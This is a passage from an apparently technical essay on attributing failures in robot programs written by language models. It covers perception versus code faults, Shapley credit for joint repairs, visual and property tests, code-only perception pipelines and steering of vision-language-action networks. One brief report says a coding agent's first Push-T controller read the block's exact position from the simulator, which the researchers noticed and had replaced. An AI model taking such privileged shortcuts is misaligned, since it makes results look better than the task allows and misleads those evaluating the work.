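| Qwen before training | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen after training | 80% | 44% | 93% |
| Human experts | 93% | 73% | 100% |

In these simulated trials with neural perception, a well-written program could stack the cubes 73% of the time, so the networks can't account for most of the untrained model's failures. The reason is visible in one of the model's programs, which moves the gripper to a point above the green cube and opens it without ever picking up the red cube. A reader can find this fault in the code, and no improvement to the detector would fix it.

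Training used exact simulator state. With neural perception, a correct program can fail because of a perception or control error, and training would then penalize correct code. Judging by the experts' stacking program, that could happen in about a quarter of runs. On a physical arm, the trained model's programs still stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 trials, compared with 21 for the experts'.

### Exact information compared with another try

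*Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a weaker form of substitution. GPT-6 Astra could query the exact state of objects during a task, but it still had to decide what to do with the answer. The analysis counts how many tasks the model failed under standard conditions but solved when it could make these queries.

Some failed tasks will succeed on a second attempt through luck alone, so the count needs a comparison. One was available from a run that nearly repeated the original conditions, except that the agent had to end each episode itself:

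| Stage where the first run failed | Number of failures | Solved in the near-repeat | Solved with the object-state query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 91 | 19% | 21% |
| Coarse | 97 | 14% | 34% |

The query solved 20 percentage points more of the failures than the near-repeat did at coarse stages, but only 2 points more, or about two failures, at precise stages. Without the near-repeat, someone might have concluded that missing information caused a fifth of the failures at precise stages.

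The agent did use the query, so it can't have failed just by ignoring the tool. More likely, it often knew well enough where the objects were but couldn't make the required movement. Results from another run, which allowed resets, fit this explanation. Of the 22 precise failures solved in exactly one of the two runs, 18 were solved with resets and 4 with the query. However, other differences between the tasks may also contribute, because the two kinds of failure come largely from different sets of tasks. Many of the coarse ones are household activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, while most of the precise ones come from three other collections.

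### When two repairs work only together

Substituting one part at a time can be misleading if a program has two faults. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 40% of its runs, and that engineers test a corrected program and a corrected detector, first separately and then together:

| Program | Detector | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 40% |
| Corrected | Original | 45% |
| Original | Corrected | 50% |
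| Corrected | Corrected | 90% |

Tested separately, the repairs add 5 and 10 percentage points, and an engineer might conclude that neither matters much. Together they add 50. The credit that each repair receives depends on which one comes first:

| Order of repair | Credit to the program | Credit to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Program first | 5 points | 45 points |
| Detector first | 40 points | 10 points |
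| Average | 22.5 points | 27.5 points |

The bottom row is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the parties who produced it. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the parts in $S$ have been repaired. The credit to part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

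The credit for part $i$ is the average gain from repairing it, taken over every order in which the engineers could make the repairs. The credits always add up to the total gain, which is 50 points here.

In the simplest case that fits these numbers, the robot already succeeds in 40 of 100 starting scenes. Another 5 need only the corrected program, 10 need only the corrected detector, 35 need both, and the last 10 fail for some other reason. In each of the 35 scenes, either fault alone is enough to ruin the run, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the failure. The Shapley value divides these 35 points equally, giving the program $5 + 17.5$ and the detector $10 + 17.5$.

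An equal division is a convention, not something the engineers discovered about the robot. It would mislead someone who can make only one repair, because correcting the detector alone would add 10 points, not 27.5.

One part can also make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a better detector raises success from 40% to 80%, a program with more retries does the same, and using both still gives 80%. Tested separately, each repair seems to be worth 40 points, but together they also add only 40. The Shapley value, which averages each repair's gain over both orders of adding them, gives each 20 points. Published gains can also depend on the order in which parts were added. In ASPIRE, evolutionary search added 10 points on top of the engine and the library, and it might have added more or less without them.

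Computing the credit requires testing every combination. For the moka-pot program and its three networks, that means 16 combinations, or 1,600 runs if each is tested 100 times. At two minutes per run, the tests would take the robot more than two days. Even then, a success rate near 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so 100 runs can't reliably distinguish 40% from 45%. Using the same starting scenes for every combination usually reduces this noise.

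The scoring can also be at fault. Li and colleagues report an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, another system for robot coding agents. In about a quarter of the episodes, the success test contradicted the instruction or included a condition missing from it. Correcting the program or the detector would be the wrong response to such a failure.

### Right answers from faulty programs

Successes can mislead a reader too. Suppose someone asks whether there is a mug to the left of the moka pot, and a language model writes this program:

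```
def answer(image):
    return "yes" if detect(image, "mug") else "no"
```

The program ignores the pot and the word "left", but it still gives the right answer whenever the mug is on the left or there is no mug. An evaluation based only on answers would count it as correct on those pictures.

Faulty programs can produce a large share of the successes. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs are sound and always right, and that the other 40 are faulty but right half the time, as can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. A quarter of the 80 right answers will then come from faulty programs.

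A *visual unit test* checks a program on a picture with a known answer, other than the picture the program was written for. A framework called ViUniT uses these tests on generated programs. For the mug program, a useful test would show the mug on the right. If each faulty program has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, one additional picture lowers the share of faulty programs among the programs that are right every time from 25% to 14%, and a second lowers it to 8%. But if the mug is on the left in every test picture, the faulty program passes them all. A sound program can also fail because the detector misses the mug in the test picture, and then someone has to work out which part caused the failure.

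PropTest's property tests check the answer instead. A test for the mug question might confirm that the answer is "yes" or "no", which the faulty program would pass. Koo and colleagues found that many wrong answers passed their tests, mainly for this reason. The tests also rejected some correct answers. On GQA, the basic tests rejected 4.3% of them, and the more demanding tests, which could query a language model, rejected 8.3%.

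PropTest still improved accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement came from including the property tests in the prompt, and very little from running them to catch bad answers. ViperGPT answered 40.1% of the GQA questions correctly with programs from Llama3-8B. In a further experiment, the model saw the tests before writing each program but the software never ran them, and accuracy rose to 45.8%. Running them as well raised it only to 46.1%.

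*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from final answers to individual steps. It divides a generated program into blocks and gives each block separate labels for whether it ran, whether its logic passed an enhanced version of PropTest, and whether the networks' outputs agreed with those of other models. The labels had 83% similarity with human labels, although comparing networks does not reveal errors they share.

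Gao and colleagues then turned the blocks into reasoning steps in English and asked models to judge them. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 82.2% of the time on whether the underlying code had run, but only 54.7% of the time on its logic and 56.8% on the returned values. A model the researchers trained for the job agreed 92.3%, 61.0% and 58.9% of the time, respectively. Even that model was much better at recognizing a step whose code had crashed than a step whose code had run but produced something wrong.

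### Why success doesn't confirm a reading of the code

Robot programs present the same difficulty. A reader of the moka-pot program may believe that line 13 stops the robot from placing a pot it isn't holding. Call this reading $H$. Under an alternative reading $A$, the vision-language model answers "yes" to everything. After a result $r$, the odds between the two readings become

$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(A \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}$$

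If the first grasp succeeds, the model answers "yes" under either reading and the pot goes to the burner. The first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds don't change. A hundred such runs would be good evidence that the grasping skill works but no evidence about the check.

A single failed grasp to which the model answers "no" rules out $A$. If the skill succeeds 80% of the time, about 4 in 20 first attempts will fail and so test the check, and an engineer can create more tests by asking the question while the gripper is empty. Successful runs also don't test any branch they never reach. For example, the line that opens the gripper after a "no" could contain a serious mistake that wouldn't show up in runs where the first grasp worked.

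Sometimes you can't tell two interpretations apart from any outcome, as with the `read_bit` network that swaps 0 and 1. You can only notice the swap by comparing the returned bits with the images.

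## Making the unexplained part smaller

Tests can measure how often a network is wrong, but they don't make the program less dependent on it. Engineers can reduce what a reader must take on trust by replacing the network's judgments with ordinary code, limiting what the network may pass to the rest of the program, or studying the calculations inside it.

### Measuring with code

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a terminal on the robot's computer and the documentation for ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and commanding its motors. The agent had no detector, grasp generator or learned skill to call, so it worked below the lowest level of abstraction that Fu and colleagues had tested. With Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 99.0% of 700 simulated episodes on the seven tasks from Fu and colleagues' benchmark. The human experts'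 programs averaged 82.6% in the benchmark's lowest-level tier, though they ran under different conditions.

One task was to fit a nut onto a peg. The overhead camera was 2.0 meters up, so the agent's program subtracted each depth reading from 2.0 to get a height. It kept the points between 0.825 and 1.3 meters, grouped neighboring pixels, discarded groups of fewer than 50 pixels and calculated where each remaining group was. After the grasp, the agent compared the gap between the fingers, 30.35 mm, with its earlier estimate of the handle's width, 30.4 mm. In this benchmark, the agent's own code calculated 94% of the positions it sent the arm to.

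The system still relies on learned perception, because Opus 5 looked at a median of 14 images per episode to identify objects and check results. The depth program calculated where each group of pixels was, but the model identified the nut by looking at a picture. The agent also writes its programs during the episode, over as many as 500 turns, so nobody can read them all before the robot moves. Performance also depends heavily on the model. In the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, which also withholds specialist perception networks, success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3% across agents.

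Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed models from the run entirely in *Embodied Turing Machines*. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote and debugged the code beforehand, and it then stayed fixed. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the code succeeded in 70.24% of episodes, compared with 31.38% for the best earlier leaderboard entry.

The perception code uses ordinary image-processing libraries. It calculates from the joint angles which pixels the robot's own arms cover and ignores them, then groups the remaining pixels that differ from the table's color. For a pixel on the edge of a group, it finds the point $p$ where the line of sight meets the table:

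$$p = c + \lambda d, \qquad \lambda = \frac{z_0 - c_z}{d_z}$$

Here $c$ is the camera's position, $d$ is the direction of the line of sight and $z_0$ is the height of the table. The code then places a known 3D model of the object near $p$ and tries different positions and rotations until the model's outline best matches the group of pixels.

A reader can check each of these steps, but the steps rely on camera settings, object shapes and a table height that RoboDojo publishes. On a real robot, somebody would have to measure them all, which Hu and colleagues call a major limitation. In the tasks that test generalization, the success rate was 77.3% in standard scenes and 54.1% in scenes with new objects, different rooms and added clutter.

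*Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026) gives a smaller example. The task is to push a T-shaped block into a target position in a two-dimensional simulator. Claude Code's first controller succeeded in all 200 episodes, but it took the block's exact position from the simulator. The researchers noticed this and asked for a version that used camera images. The new version finds the block's pixels using the simulator's known colors and fits a T-shaped outline to them. The paper describes no learned perception in this version.

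The image-based controller succeeded in 97.2% of episodes, compared with 62.5% for a released diffusion policy, a neural network trained on 200 human demonstrations. That policy covered 87.4% of the target on average, so it often came close to the required 95%. Since 97.2% of 200 isn't a whole number, the number of trials may not have been 200. The project, which also covered the other letters of the alphabet, took about 221 hours of agent time and cost between $1,500 and $2,000.

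All three results come from simulation. A reader also has to check each claim that a policy consists only of code, because the code may still call a neural network. The fixed controllers in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) make no language-model calls while the robot runs, but they call a segmentation network. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) leaves VLAs out of its functions because the same call may succeed in one episode and fail in the next, but its programs can still call the segmentation model SAM 3.

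### Thresholds compared with a named call

To see what a reader gains, suppose an engineer replaced the moka-pot program's detector with this function:

```
def find_pot(height, saturation):
    mask = (height > 0.08) & (height < 0.22) & (saturation < 0.25)
    for group in connected_groups(mask):
        if group.pixels > 400 and 0.07 < group.width < 0.14:
            return group
    return None
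```

The heights and widths are in meters, and saturation runs from 0 for gray to 1 for a vivid color. A reader can work out that the function misses a bright red moka pot and can return a gray mug 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide. The call `detect(image, "moka pot")` doesn't show how the network would treat either object. If `find_pot` misses a pot, an engineer can print the measurements and see which condition failed. Hu and colleagues found such a fault in their own code, where a fixed size threshold had removed a small watch.

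The function's name is still misleading, because the six numbers describe a gray object of a certain size, not a moka pot. Replacing a network with code doesn't guarantee module-wise faithfulness. In one failure reported by Hu and colleagues, the perception code identified a dartboard as a headset. A reader may also struggle to predict what `find_pot` will return for a particular photograph, since that depends on how gray the steel looks under the kitchen light. For a common object, they might predict the neural detector's output more accurately just by looking at the picture.

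The strongest objection to this approach is that the programs are long. Hu and colleagues' library and task programs come to about 66,000 lines, including 5,300 for perception. At one line per second, reading all the code would take more than 18 hours. Each line has an explanation, so the code is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could simulate all of it.

Engineers can repair one fault without understanding all 66,000 lines. They can trace a wrong value back to the line that produced it, change that line and rerun the tests. This works best when the program detects that something has gone wrong, but Hu and colleagues' programs reported no problem in 22% of the validation episodes that had one.

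### Restricting what a network may pass on

An end-to-end policy passes long lists of unnamed numbers from one layer to the next, and any of them may affect the movement. Engineers can instead separate perception from control and pass only a few named values between them. The first Push-T controller received five values, which were two coordinates each for the pusher and the block, and the block's angle.

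A message of five numbers, each with 1,000 possible levels, holds at most $5 \log_2 1000 \approx 50$ bits. A vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers could hold 16,000 bits. An object in the background can affect the next push only by changing one of the five numbers, and a trace can record all of them.

Quentin Delfosse and colleagues applied this idea to Atari games in 2024 with successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. The first stage turns each frame into a list of objects with properties such as position. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. The last stage chooses an action using only these named quantities. The researchers reported scores competitive with those of conventional deep networks.

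The named quantities also exposed a flaw in how agents play Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by tracking the opponent instead of the ball, but it then plays badly if the opponent behaves differently. The researchers could see this dependence in the SCoBot and remove the opponent from its inputs. An agent that works directly from pixels can have the same flaw, but it has no named inputs that would reveal it.

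These experiments used OCAtari, software that can read objects' positions from the game's memory, so the scores are weak evidence of what would happen with a learned extractor that made mistakes. INSIGHT, an object-centric system that Lirui Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns its extractor by training a small network to imitate larger vision models. It keeps adjusting that network while the agent learns to play. The adjustments can make the coordinates more useful for the game, but they also make concept leakage possible, because a number called "ball position" may come to encode something else that raises the score.

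The robot studies give some idea of how much extraction errors matter. Each row below compares control code that received exact values from the simulator with code that had to estimate them from camera images:

| Task | Exact values | Values from images |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, flat simulator | 100% | 97.2% |
| Pushing letters A to Z, flat simulator | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Pushing letters A to Z, simulated Franka arm | 99.2% | 89.8% |
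| Hu and colleagues' comparison on RoboDojo | 63% when measured, 83% when exact | |

For the last row, Hu and colleagues ran the same program on both kinds of input, so 20 percentage points of success depended on the accuracy of the measurements. Part of the gap for the Franka arm may instead come from the randomized targets in the image-based trials.

A short list can also leave out something the task needs. Hu and colleagues report a failure in which the gripper closed on the hem of a shirt and the cloth slipped out. Their code represents contact with soft objects only coarsely, so it often can't determine how the gripper is holding them. A planner that receives only the positions of the pot and the burner can't avoid a mug that isn't on the list. Engineers can add values to the list, but then the reader has more to check.

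The nut task may be another example. Three earlier coding agents succeeded in 0 to 9% of trials, and Chu and colleagues attribute this partly to an interface that didn't provide force readings. Their own agent had those readings and succeeded every time. But human experts succeeded 80% of the time through the restricted interface, so the missing readings can't be the whole explanation.

### Changing values inside a VLA

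If a program keeps its VLA, researchers can study how the network produces movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined feed-forward layers, each of which computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input $x$, while the vectors $w_i$ don't change after training. The researchers found the words that each vector makes most likely and grouped vectors with related words, such as words about slowness. They then held the weights of one group at a chosen value while the network ran.

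In simulation, the gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on the settings. On a physical arm, with ten runs per condition, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements between steps, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands while the researchers recorded what the modified networks would have commanded. The test therefore doesn't show that the arm can finish a task at the slower speed.

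An engineer could use this method to add a readable setting to a skill, such as `grasp_skill(..., slow=8)`. The setting's name would need testing, like any other function name. Häon and colleagues warn that one group may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a larger intervention. They recorded a network's internal values, called *activations*, during task A and wrote them into the same network during task B:

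$$H_t^B \leftarrow H_t^A$$

Here $H_t$ stands for the activations at time step $t$ in the chosen layers. The robot should look for the cup in the new scene if these activations represent a goal such as picking up the cup, or repeat the old movement if they represent a path. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a related test on a physical arm, the researchers moved the target block by 10 to 15 cm. The gripper closed at the block's old position in all 50 runs, sometimes on another block and sometimes on nothing.

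The simulated result doesn't establish that $\pi_{0.5}$ ignores object positions when it runs normally. The researchers replaced activations in two late layers of the part that generates actions, where the network may already have converted the camera input into a path. The effect was also much weaker in other VLAs, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean that the movements resembled the two tasks equally often.

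Their tests with blank instructions are more relevant to the phrase "by the handle" on line 11. Without an instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success fell from 90% to 6% on LIBERO's goal suite, but only from 88% to 62% on the spatial suite. All five VLAs they studied had the instruction in their activations, but four relied more on the images when the scene alone identified the task. So finding "handle" in a network's activations wouldn't show that the word affects the grasp. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) investigates where $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 process changes to the instruction.

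A description of a network's activations can also look accurate but omit information the network needs. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features that people can try to name. One version averaged the activations over the 50 positions in an action chunk. It reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but putting the reconstruction back into $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

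### Explaining one call

Most of these results are averages over many runs, while an accident investigator wants to know why a particular grasp failed. To study one call on line 11, an engineer could restore the same starting scene and record the network's activations for "by the handle" and "by the lid". Swapping the activations one layer at a time could identify the layers that change where the fingers go, but might not explain why the fingers missed the handle by 1 cm. The engineer would also need access to the network's weights, which companies don't provide for many of the models that answer queries like the one on line 13.

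A detector's result can be easier to explain if the network calculates it from a few meaningful values. For instance, when the moka-pot program reports no pot, an engineer can check whether it discarded a well-matched region because SAM 3's presence score was low. If so, that explains the result, but not why the score was low.

In the moka-pot program, line 13 is the easiest to replace. The finger-gap check that OpenRUA's agent used on the nut would work, although any other object as wide as the handle would also pass. `find_pot` could replace the detector in a kitchen with one familiar pot and steady lighting. Elsewhere, the detector is probably the better choice, and line 10 already limits its influence on the arm to a single position. The grasp on line 11 is the hardest to make readable. An engineer can write it as explicit motion code, which requires accurate measurements of the pot and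 the contact, or keep the VLA and rely mainly on tests of its behavior.
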